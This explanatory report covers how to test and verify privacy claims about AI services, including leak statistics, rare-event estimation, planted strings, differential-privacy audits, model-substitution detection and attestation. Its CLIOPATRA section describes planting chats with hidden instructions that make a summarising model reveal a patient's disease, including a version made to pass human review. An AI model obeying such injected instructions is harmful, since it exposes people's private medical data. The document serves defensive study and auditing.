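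Writing style may be enough to identify some people. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised her in unpublished drafts, including text from her school days. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) says that the snippets were 150 words long and Claude named her each time. But Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names, and a journalist's informal test does not show how often it could identify members of the public.

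### Why inference defeats an output filter

An assistant can state a fact that it has inferred. For example, it might read an employee's messages and tell her manager that she is probably pregnant. A filter that compares answers with records could miss this, because the pregnancy may not be in any of them. A filter could instead block every statement about pregnancy, but it would also block many that nobody objects to.

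An assistant can also give enough detail for a reader to work out who someone is. When Wen and Li told models to protect the interviewees' privacy, 58% of the answers that withheld a name still described the person's distinguishing details. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering at two named institutions. A filter that looks for personal names would pass this answer, but a reader could probably find the person with a web search.

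Better detectors can reduce the risk of identification but cannot guarantee against it. Wen and Li trained a small model to mark identifying phrases, using records of the clues used in earlier attacks. Removing those phrases cut the average rate of correct identification from 75.1% to 35.1%, while masking names and similar items cut it only to 62.0%. The 35.1% rate could rise if attackers use a stronger model or someone publishes a new web page about the person.

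### Which claims a vendor can prove

| "The system cannot output …" | Proof possible? | Conditions or obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A listed string or a fixed format | Yes | A correct checker must control every output channel. The proof does not cover rewritten versions. |
| A message outside an approved list | Yes | The same checker is needed. The choice of message can still reveal something. |
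| More than a set number of bits about a secret | Yes | The list must be short, with a cap on answers that also works across accounts. |
| Anything that depends on a particular record | Yes | Neither training nor the context may depend on the record, and nor may the system's other actions. |
| A phone number in any form a reader could decode | Not by inspecting text | The filter may not know the code or have time to break it. |
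| Details that together identify someone | Not by inspecting text | The answer depends on what the reader knows or can find. |
| Clues to a private fact | Not by inspecting text | A better model may infer more from the same words. |
| A false statement about a real person | Not by inspecting text | The text does not show whether it is true. |

Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate for rules about meaning that no filter can enforce exactly, and stating the expected use and the kind of attacker. The clinic can give its treatment notes stronger protection by keeping them away from the booking assistant, but it still can't prove that nobody will work out Whitlock's diagnosis from Dr Reyes's timetable.

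## Testing for leaks, and what a clean result shows

Even if a vendor cannot prove that its service never leaks personal data, a tester can measure how often it does. The simplest test is to send ordinary requests and count the leaks. If there are none, the leak rate may be zero, or too low for the test to detect.

### Zero leaks in n tests

Suppose a share p of a service's answers leak, and a tester examines n independent answers. The probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest leak rate that still fits a clean result, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

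(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

| Clean answers | Leak rate is below | Leaks a day still possible at a million answers |
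| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

Doctors use the same rule for complications that have not yet occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications. Drug companies use it for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Leaks can look more common than they are for the same reason. 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate, so a service that never leaks still gets a limit of 0.3% after 1,000 tests.

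Confirming the dental clinic's limit of one leak per 100,000 conversations would take 300,000 test conversations with no leaks. A service that only just met the limit would have a 5% chance of passing. One that leaked half as often would pass 22% of the time, and one that leaked a tenth as often would pass 74% of the time. A vendor therefore needs either a service much better than the limit or a larger test that can be passed with a few leaks. If there is one leak in n conversations, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 4.7/n, so the clinic would need about 474,000 conversations.

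Testers can sometimes run fewer tests by testing only the requests that could leak. Suppose only 1% of the clinic's conversations give the model any patient's data, and the clinic has a proof that the other 99% cannot leak from the patient file. To show that fewer than one in a million conversations leak from the file, the tester has to show that fewer than one in 10,000 do within that 1%, which takes 30,000 clean tests instead of three million.

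*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how well a clean result distinguishes a service from one that fails half as often, which is the improvement safety reports most commonly claim. With 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. The same test can therefore give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

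### Imperfect judges and similar prompts

Someone or something has to judge whether each answer contains a leak. This may be a person, a detector or a language model, and all of them miss some leaks. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relation between the true rate p and the share of answers that the judge flags:

share flagged = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

If the judge flags nothing in n answers, the leak rate p multiplied by the judge's recall must be below about 3/n. With a recall of 80%, the limit on p is 3/(0.8n), or 3.75/n. After 10,000 clean answers, a system that gives a million answers a day could therefore still leak up to about 375 times a day. Recall is an estimate, so a cautious tester would use the low end of its likely range.

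A judge that raises false alarms needs another correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates on separate examples that people have labelled, then rearranges the relation above:

p = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 120 of 100,000 answers. The formula gives about 25 leaks, but if the false-positive rate were 0.12%, it would give none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. When leaks are rare, it is unstable even with a good judge. It is simpler to have people read the 120 flagged answers and discard the false alarms, so that the tester has to correct only for recall.

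A service's filter cannot be tested with the same detector it uses to find personal data. If the filter misses a phone number, that detector will miss it again at the same settings, so the test will come back clean however much the service leaks. The relevant measure is the test detector's recall on text that has already passed the filter, which is zero in this case.

A different detector helps, but it probably has trouble with many of the same texts. Suppose the second detector finds 90% of all personal data but only 40% of what the first one misses. The limit is then 3/(0.4n), not 3/(0.9n). The clinic could also search the answers for values from its own patient file, including values spelled out in words, and have people read a random sample.

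Near-duplicate prompts reduce the value of a test too. If a tester writes 500 prompts and makes 20 versions of each by changing the names, the 10,000 answers are not independent. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent tests they are worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of versions of each prompt and r measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If all 20 versions always behave the same way, r is 1 and the test is worth only 500 answers, with a limit of 0.6%. If r is 0.1, it is worth about 3,450, with a limit of 0.09%. A clean test gives no information about r, because there are no leaks to compare. The tester has to assume a value or write prompts that really differ.

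The prompts must also resemble what users will send. Kaur treats this as a separate condition because a larger sample of unrepresentative prompts does not help. If the clinic's patients write in Spanish and refer back to earlier messages, testing with 300,000 short English questions provides little evidence of how often the assistant leaks personal data to them.

### Repeated attempts

A user who can try many times needs only one success. If each attempt leaks the data with probability p, then k independent attempts produce at least one leak with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A leak that occurs in one of every 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 30,000.

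Two services can leak at the same average rate but differ in how easily an attacker can exploit them. Suppose every prompt to the first service has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking personal data each time, while on the second, one prompt in 10,000 leaks every time and the rest never do. A tester who sends 10,000 random prompts once each has the same 63% chance of finding a leak in either service. But an attacker who finds the bad prompt on the second service can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

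The tester has to repeat prompts to find out which kind of service it is. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 answers for each combination of prompt and settings in its first phase. Every model it tested sometimes gave an unsafe answer, even with the same prompt and settings. The paper measured unsafe answers to harmful requests, not leaks of personal data, but the same arithmetic applies to leaks. A prompt that leaks 5% of the time has an 86% chance of showing no leak in three tries.

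Repetition also makes it harder to predict how many leaks a live service will have. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates that number by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests, but calls the result a first approximation that assumes independent requests under fixed conditions. It does not cover users who change their requests after each answer.

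### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Nobody can read enough answers to measure a one-in-a-billion leak directly. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an estimate accurate to about 10% would take roughly 100 billion answers. Testers with access to the model can make the estimate with far fewer.

Testers can calculate the probability that the model outputs one exact string in one place without sampling. For example, they can put Dana Whitlock's number after "Her number is" and multiply the probabilities that the model gives each of the number's tokens. But the model might also write the number later in the answer or in another form, which this calculation doesn't cover.

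Yang and colleagues use a related method to find the probability that a particular token appears anywhere in an answer. At each step, as long as the token has not yet appeared, they record the probability that it comes next. They add these probabilities for each answer and average the totals over many answers. Even answers that never contain the token contribute to the estimate.

Most leaks can take too many forms for this. Yang and colleagues' main method instead trains a copy of the model to produce the rare output often, then corrects for the change. Each rare output y that the copy writes counts as

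weight(y) = P_original(y) / P_copy(y)

and every other answer counts as zero. If the copy writes the forbidden output in one answer out of ten, and each time the original model was 100 million times less likely to write it, the average is 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, or one in a billion. The training includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise a few outputs can have enormous weights and make the estimate unreliable.

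Tests of the method covered more than 300 rare events in two small models, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Most of these events were the appearance of certain tokens in the output. For single-token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. That is imprecise, but good enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million.

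The estimate can be far too low. If the copy learns to write Whitlock's number in digits but not in words, the estimate will leave out leaks where the number is spelled out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of stability can still look good when this happens.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no extra training. The software generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It copies answers in sparse groups that may lead to the rare output and drops some from crowded groups. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the final estimate is correct on average.

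The gains are modest so far. The team tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, where the chance of a toxic story was about 1.24 in 100,000. Their best version gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, but the typical spread between runs was larger than the estimate itself. Testers can reuse the samples if they later widen the definition of a failure, for example to include a number written in words.

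Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found two common faults in methods that estimate how often a model produces a rare output. Some return exactly zero because their search never finds an input that triggers the output, and a careless reader could mistake that zero for proof of safety. Others give estimates that are too high. In the paper's tests on very small models, the best method depended on whether an underestimate or an overestimate would be worse. For personal data, a buyer would usually prefer an overestimate.

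None of these experiments measured leaks of personal data or used the largest models. The methods also need more access than a customer of a hosted service normally has, so the vendor would have to run them or let an auditor do so.

### Planting strings and looking for them

To trace a leak to its source, a tester can plant data that exists nowhere else. The clinic could add an invented patient to the patient file, with an email address that contains 20 random letters and digits. If that address appears in an answer, the model almost certainly got it from the file, because the string is too long to produce by chance. The clinic can search answers, tool calls and logs for the exact string, so it doesn't need a detector to judge the result.

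The test measures different things depending on where the tester plants the string. A string in the training text tests for memorisation. One in a document the user should not be able to open tests access controls, and one in another customer's data tests whether the vendor keeps customers' data separate. Random strings are hard to guess but look unlike most personal data, so a filter may treat them differently. The clinic should also plant ordinary names and numbers, even though a match would then be weaker evidence of a leak.

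With access to token probabilities, testers can detect memorisation even if the model never writes the string. They compare the planted string with others of the same format that they did not plant, and rank them all by how probable the model finds them:

exposure = log₂(number of strings / rank of the planted string)

If the planted string ranks first among a million candidates, its exposure is about 20 bits, which is strong evidence that the model has memorized it. A rank near the middle gives about one bit, as expected for a string absent from the training data.

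The 3/n rule works here too. If testers plant 300 different strings and recover none, they can say with 95% confidence that their method would recover fewer than 1% of such strings, though a better method might recover more.

### Completing and recognising training text

Regurgitation tests check whether a model reproduces real training data. Subramani and colleagues, for example, gave Pythia models the text that preceded each item of personal data in the training set. The largest model reproduced area codes about five times as often as whole phone numbers. Testers should count such partial matches too, because an area code alone can suggest where someone lives.

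When the lead-in text was shortened to only ten tokens, the same model's continuations still had an average similarity of 0.34 to the original data, where 1 is an exact match. Some of that similarity comes from text that is easy to guess, such as the ".com" at the end of an email address. To separate memorization from guessing, testers can run the same prompts on a model that was not trained on the text, if they have one.

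A membership test checks whether a particular text was in the training data, without making the model reproduce it. The tester looks at whether the model assigns the text a higher probability than similar texts that were not in training. For the clinic, the test could reveal that Whitlock is a patient even if the model never writes her name.

The comparison texts must be similar to the training texts. If the clinic compares old patient records from the training data with new ones, the test may detect only that the model predicts older dates and drug names better. To avoid this problem, the tester can write 200 planted records, choose 100 at random for training and keep the rest for comparison. If the model's results then differ reliably between the two groups, the training must have caused the difference.

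A successful membership test would refute a vendor's claim that it never trained on the file. A failed test would be weak evidence for the claim, because the records may have influenced the model too little for the test to detect.

### Auditing a claimed epsilon

The same approach can test a claim of differential privacy. The auditor trains the model many times, sometimes with a planted record and sometimes without it, and then tries to tell which models had the record. Let T be the share of models with the record that the auditor identifies correctly, and F the share of the others that the auditor wrongly says had it. If the claim is true, then

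T ≤ e^ε × F + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((T − δ) / F)

Suppose a vendor claims that ε is at most 2. An auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, then correctly identifies 400 of the first group and wrongly flags 10 of the second. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate T is at least about 37% and the false positive rate F is at most about 1.8%. With a tiny δ, ε is then at least 3, so the vendor's claim is false.

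If the auditor does no better than chance, the formula gives only ε ≥ 0, which is true of every system. The actual ε could still be 2 or 200, since another auditor might find a better way to tell the models apart. The number of models also limits what an audit can refute. With 1,000 models of each kind, even a perfect result shows only that ε is at least about 5.6, so the audit could not refute a claim that ε is at most 8.

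Training a large model thousands of times is too expensive, so auditors usually create many test records, randomly choose which to include in a single training run, and use a calculation that works with one run. The result is still only a lower limit on leakage. Evidence for an upper limit has to come from the proof and a check that the code follows it.

### People who want a leak

Attackers look for requests that ordinary users almost never send. They may reword a request, claim to have permission, ask for the answer in a disguised form, spread the request over several conversations, or plant instructions in text that the system will read. They can also adjust each attempt based on the previous answer. A useful test covers every method available to the attackers that the restriction is said to stop.

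A failed attack is good evidence that a system is safe only if the attack would probably have worked on a leaky one. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a single failure is nine times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one. With fixed prompts, a tester would need about 4,400 clean answers to get equally strong evidence that a system leaks in 0.05% of its answers rather than 0.1%. But if an attack worked on 90% of both safe and unsafe systems, the tester couldn't use its failure to tell them apart.

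Testers can check their methods by first attacking a copy of the service in which someone else has planted a weakness. If they don't find it, their failure to break the real service is little evidence that it is secure.

### CLIOPATRA and the summaries of private chats

A 2026 attack called CLIOPATRA shows how a determined tester can find leaks that several layers of protection miss. It targeted Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises how people use Claude so that staff can study patterns without reading the chats (*Clio*, 2024).

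In Clio, a small model briefly describes each chat, with instructions to leave out personal data. Software then groups similar descriptions and drops any group with too few chats or users. A larger model summarises each remaining group, and another model rates each summary's privacy from 1 to 5 so that Clio can remove summaries rated 1 or 2. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, the company's tests validated that the outputs "contain no identifiable private information" when used as intended.

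In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They ran the test 100 times, each with 1,000 real chats from WildChat and a different synthetic chat describing a patient's age, sex, symptoms and disease. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to identify the disease from a list of 47.

The attacker added 49 chats that resembled the target chat and contained hidden instructions for Clio's models. The copy of Clio dropped groups of fewer than 50 chats, so the planted chats' group would reach the minimum only with the target chat in it. If Clio grouped the target chat with them, the instructions told the summarising model to include the disease in its summary, which the attacker could read.

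The team ran the attack on copies of Clio that used four families of models. The table shows percentages of the 100 target chats. In the third column, the attacker used another language model to read the summaries and always gave an answer. Without any summaries, the attacker would have been right 22% of the time. In the last column, the attacker answered only when a summary clearly matched the patient and named a disease.

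| Models in the copy | Target joined the planted chats | Correct disease, always answering | Answered only with a clear match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 89% | 81% | 65% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% | 19% |
| Llama | 52% | 42% | 20% |
| Claude | 43% | 39% | 17% |

When the attacker answered only if there was a clear match, the answers were correct 98.4% of the time with Qwen and every time with the other models. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen, for which Anthropic did not design Clio's instructions. The 17% for Claude is more relevant to Anthropic's system, though even that copy of Clio used a newer summarising model than the original, which is no longer available.

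In a separate test where the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 summaries across the four copies clearly revealed the disease. The model that rated privacy gave none of them a 1 or 2 and gave more than half the top score, so a tester who used it as the judge would have reported no leaks. Its explanations cited the absence of names and places and the presence of only common medical details.

The attack became much less effective as the number of other chats grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the share of diseases that the attacker could clearly identify fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000, but was still 2% among 100,000.

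Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on URANIA, a similar system with differential privacy. At ε = 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's clear matches were correct, because the added randomness sometimes put an unrelated disease into a summary. At ε = 50, 58% to 100% were correct. Even an ε of 25 is far too high for a useful guarantee, and URANIA's summaries are considerably less useful than Clio's. URANIA's developers had earlier audited Clio with a different attack, which mostly failed and gave little sign of the leaks CLIOPATRA later found.

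### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the weakness before they published. By their account, the company commented on how feasible the attack would be, acknowledged the general risk and described defences it was exploring, such as better filtering and restricted access to Clio. The researchers doubt these defences will be enough without a formal guarantee.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a spring 2026 pilot in which three outside research groups studied Claude conversations through the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. The company published the summaries in August and also gave them to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to try to identify someone. They could not identify any users, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*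 (2026). They did link one summary to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to require more users per group in future studies.

The Imperial team worked only from the published summaries, whereas CLIOPATRA depends on adding chats before Clio writes the summaries. Anthropic called this kind of attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. Anthropic reveals the dates of a study only afterwards, draws a random sample from a very large number of conversations, and has staff review every summary before release.

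Random sampling is a strong practical defence. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to send about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and there would still be a 99.9% chance that the sample left out the target chat. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's details in advance, and that attackers already send large numbers of automated chats. They also designed a version of the attack whose summaries look harmless to a human reviewer.

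Anthropic's defences probably make the attack impractical against a chosen person at present because of the resources it would take. This could change if the company expands the programme or attackers find a more efficient method. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system, but the Imperial test does not rule it out.

### Why ordinary use is a poor guide to attacks

The leak rate in ordinary use is an average over the requests that ordinary users send. Suppose one unusual request makes the clinic's assistant reveal a phone number half the time, but only one in a billion ordinary users would send it. A test of 300,000 ordinary conversations would almost certainly find no leak, but an attacker who knew the request would need only about two tries to get the number.

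A service that leaks less often in ordinary use is not necessarily harder to attack. One service may often leak personal data in ordinary answers but have strict access controls that keep an attacker from reaching anything more valuable. Another may rarely leak in ordinary use because its filter catches every number in the usual format, yet reveal the whole patient file to anyone who asks for the digits in words.

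Testers can measure a success rate for attackers, counting attackers or attacks rather than answers. If ten skilled people each spend a week attacking a service and all fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of similar people would succeed in a week (the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10)). This assumes that the ten worked separately and are typical of the people who will attack the service. It doesn't cover people with more time, better tools or methods published later.

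### Results that settle a question

One confirmed leak refutes the claim that a system cannot leak. The tester first has to rule out a mistake, such as a coincidental match or a number the user typed earlier. Repeating the leak with a new planted string is usually enough. Kaur points out that a clean result hardly helps to decide whether a system can fail in rare cases, because a system that fails once in a billion answers will pass almost any test. The limit of 3/n never reaches zero, however many clean answers a vendor collects.

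A single leak doesn't necessarily disprove a claim about a rate. Suppose the clinic's assistant is claimed to leak in at most one of every 100,000 conversations. If it leaked at exactly that rate, a tester would expect three leaks in 300,000 conversations. At 95% confidence, zero leaks in a test of that size would confirm that the assistant meets the limit, and seven or more would show that it doesn't. With one to six leaks, the tester needs more conversations to decide. The tester should fix the size of the test in advance, since someone who keeps testing until the results look favorable can make a bad service look good.

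After finding a leak, a vendor will usually change the service and run the test again. The second test needs new prompts, because the change may block only the requests that leaked the first time. The count of clean conversations also has to restart at zero, because even if 200,000 conversations were clean under the old filter, the same conversations might leak under the new one.

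## Checking that the running service is the one that was tested

A leak test covers only the version of the service that was tested. The vendor can later replace the model, edit its instructions, change the filter's threshold or add an output channel, and customers may not hear about it. Even a small change can expose personal data. If the dental clinic's vendor switched Microsoft's filter from its default mode to asynchronous mode, the filter would still flag the same phone numbers, but patients could read them before it did.

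*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes to running services. In 2025, rogue employees or bad updates altered Grok's instructions on X three times. The same year, infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified them. At the peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

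Vendors can also save money by quietly running a cheaper substitute. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) mentions smaller models, more heavily compressed copies and cheaper hidden instructions. Any of these could change the leak rate. In Khan and Sohel's experiments, for example, four-bit compression brought back answers that a model had unlearned. Switching only some conversations can also matter. Suppose the tested model leaks in one of 100,000 conversations and a cheaper one leaks in one of 1,000. If the vendor sends 10% of conversations to the cheaper model, the overall rate rises to about 11 in 100,000.

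### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the buyer can check | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions through the interface | How often answers leak, and whether the model's behaviour has changed | The vendor may recognise test questions, and internal channels stay hidden |
| Configuration and logs | Model version, filter threshold, where text goes | The vendor writes these records and may leave things out |
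| Source code and weights | How the controls work, and the probability of particular outputs | The live service may run different code or weights |
| Running the system oneself | The exact files in use and every output channel | The buyer may misconfigure it, or it may call outside services |

A buyer who can see the configuration should ask for a hash of the model, the filter and the settings file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. But a hash from the vendor shows only what the vendor says it is running. Song makes the same objection to signed receipts, since the party that signs them is the one that might be cheating.

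### Detecting a change from outside

Chauvin and colleagues developed a test that uses few resources and needs only the model's answers. With greedy decoding, most prompts produce the same first token every time. On a few prompts, which they call border inputs, two tokens tie for the highest score, and tiny rounding differences decide which appears. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so only one of the two tokens appears.

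To set up the test, the tester sends very short prompts three times each, keeps five that gave varying answers, and records 50 answers to each. A later check takes three new answers per prompt. If each prompt has two equally likely one-word answers, an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times on a given prompt 25% of the time, and on all five prompts about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵).

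On small open models, the test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, and 87% of the time when the change was a single step of further training. The team also monitored 53 commercial endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for each of these low-priced endpoints.

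Either new hardware or new weights can set off the alarm, so the clinic can't tell from an alarm what changed. The team also found no border inputs on 22% of the 131 endpoints it searched. Most importantly for a buyer, the test would probably miss a new filter threshold, because a filter for personal data has no reason to act on the first word of a reply to a meaningless prompt. To monitor the filter, the clinic could regularly ask the assistant to repeat 100 invented phone numbers in various formats. If the filter used to remove 95 and now removes 80, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

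A vendor might also send only some requests to another model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. They run their own copy of that model and calculate a score for each answer:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how improbable token t is under the model, Hₜ is its expected value at that position, and σₜ² is its variance. A typical answer scores around 0. Honest providers use different randomness settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for this before counting the answers that score above 3.

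The team tested this with 200 requests per audit. On 26 endpoints that the team judged honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. In 13 of 16 settings, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute that wrote 10% of the answers. But it detected the previous release of the Qwen model at most 7% of the time, even when that release wrote a quarter of the answers, if it ran on its developer's own platform and wrote long answers with default settings. A vendor's accidental rollback to an older release could therefore go unnoticed.

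The method requires the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model. Tests that compare samples of text without the weights can be much weaker. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that one such test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a substitute. The prompts also have to look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider could otherwise recognise an audit and send those requests to the advertised model (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025).

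### How attestation works

Attestation replaces the vendor's word with a statement signed by the hardware. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it to show that a particular filter program handled an answer. At the clinic, it would work like this:

1. The vendor publishes the source code of a program that passes every message through the filter, along with the filter's settings. Anyone can build the program and calculate its hash.
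2. The vendor's server loads the program into an enclave, an isolated part of the machine that even its operating system cannot read or change. The hardware calculates a hash of what it loaded, called the measurement.
3. A patient sends message x, and the program produces answer r. The program asks the hardware for an attestation that contains the measurement and a hash of x and r together.
4. The hardware signs the attestation with a key that the vendor cannot access. A certificate from the hardware maker or cloud provider confirms that the key is genuine.
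5. The clinic's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published hash, and recalculates the hash of x and r.

The filter's threshold has to be part of what the hardware measures, or the vendor could change it without changing the measurement. The clinic also needs protection against the reuse of old attestations. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which presents an attested router for requests to language models, describes how to include a fresh random number and the connection's encryption key in the attestation, so that it applies only to the current connection.

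Jin and colleagues built their system on Amazon's cloud. In simulated attacks, they changed a line of the filter's code, a byte of the attestation or the answer itself, and the check detected the change every time. Generating answers and running the filters took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each attestation added a tenth of a second. The server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent for a typical server that could run the same assistant.

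The attestation establishes which code ran, but that code may still work poorly. One of the filters in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of unsafe texts, so many unsafe answers could have come with a valid attestation. A dishonest developer can also study the published filter and find wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

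Their experiment also shows how easily part of a service can fall outside the attestation. Llama Guard, the filter model, ran outside the enclave. The program sent text to another company, OpenRouter, which ran the model and returned the result. The attestation therefore identifies the program but not the model that checked the text. Similarly, if another part of the clinic's system copies conversations into a log, an attestation of the filter program does not cover that log.

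### Apple's log of releases

A customer who checks a measurement needs to know which measurements are acceptable. With Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which runs larger AI models for iPhones, iPads and Macs, the user's device gets this information from a public log. Apple promised to publish every production version of the software and list each one in a log that it can add to but not secretly alter, according to the announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). The device encrypts each request so that only machines whose measurements match a release in the log can read it. Apple's explanation of this step also appears in a post on ComputerBase.

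The log makes it difficult for Apple to show auditors one version and run another. A logged release can still have flaws, so someone has to examine it. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that researchers can inspect releases, check that the log is consistent and run a release on their own Macs. Apple has published the source code for only some components.

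Users also have to trust whoever controls the signing keys. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security review, argues that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns those keys. A service that runs on another company's hardware divides that trust between two companies. Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to keep users' data away from Apple and others rather than to restrict what the model writes, but a vendor could use the same kind of log to show customers when it changed a filter.

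Anyone who steals a signing key can sign a false attestation. *Crossroads* (2026) cites research in which attackers forged attestations. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack used equipment costing under $1,000 to read memory traffic and extract secret keys from Intel and AMD servers, including attestation keys in some cases. Both makers responded that physical attacks were outside the scope of their products' protections. This is a serious gap here because the vendor or its hosting company often has physical access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a further endorsement from an organisation as a defence.

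### Proving which model wrote an answer

Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer without relying on trusted hardware. The vendor first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, called a commitment, that commits it to a specific set of model weights. For each answer, the vendor then generates a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

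The check relies on random tests that a wrong result almost never passes. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a server claims that matrices A and B multiply to give C. The checker picks a random list of numbers, r, and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

To check a claim that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C, a verifier can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. This takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate tests to check all of a model's calculations together.

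Two systems from late 2026 show recent progress. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves every token of an answer from a medium-sized open model on a single graphics card. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, which handles a much larger model. Most of the figures below come from Solberg's comparison, but the figure for FlashProve's slowdown comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

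| | Sable | FlashProve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token) |
| Tokens checked per proof | Every token of the answer | One by default |
| Proving time | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Slowdown compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
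| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

The slowdowns have different baselines, so they can't be compared directly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that published systems need about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds of proving time per token. As recently as 2024, a leading system took up to 15 minutes to prove one answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

Proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs about 6.4 cents. A service that handles a million such requests a day would pay $64,000 daily to prove them all, or $640 to prove a random 1%. That sample would almost certainly expose a vendor that used another model for 10% of its answers, as long as the vendor had to commit to each answer before learning whether the buyer would check it.

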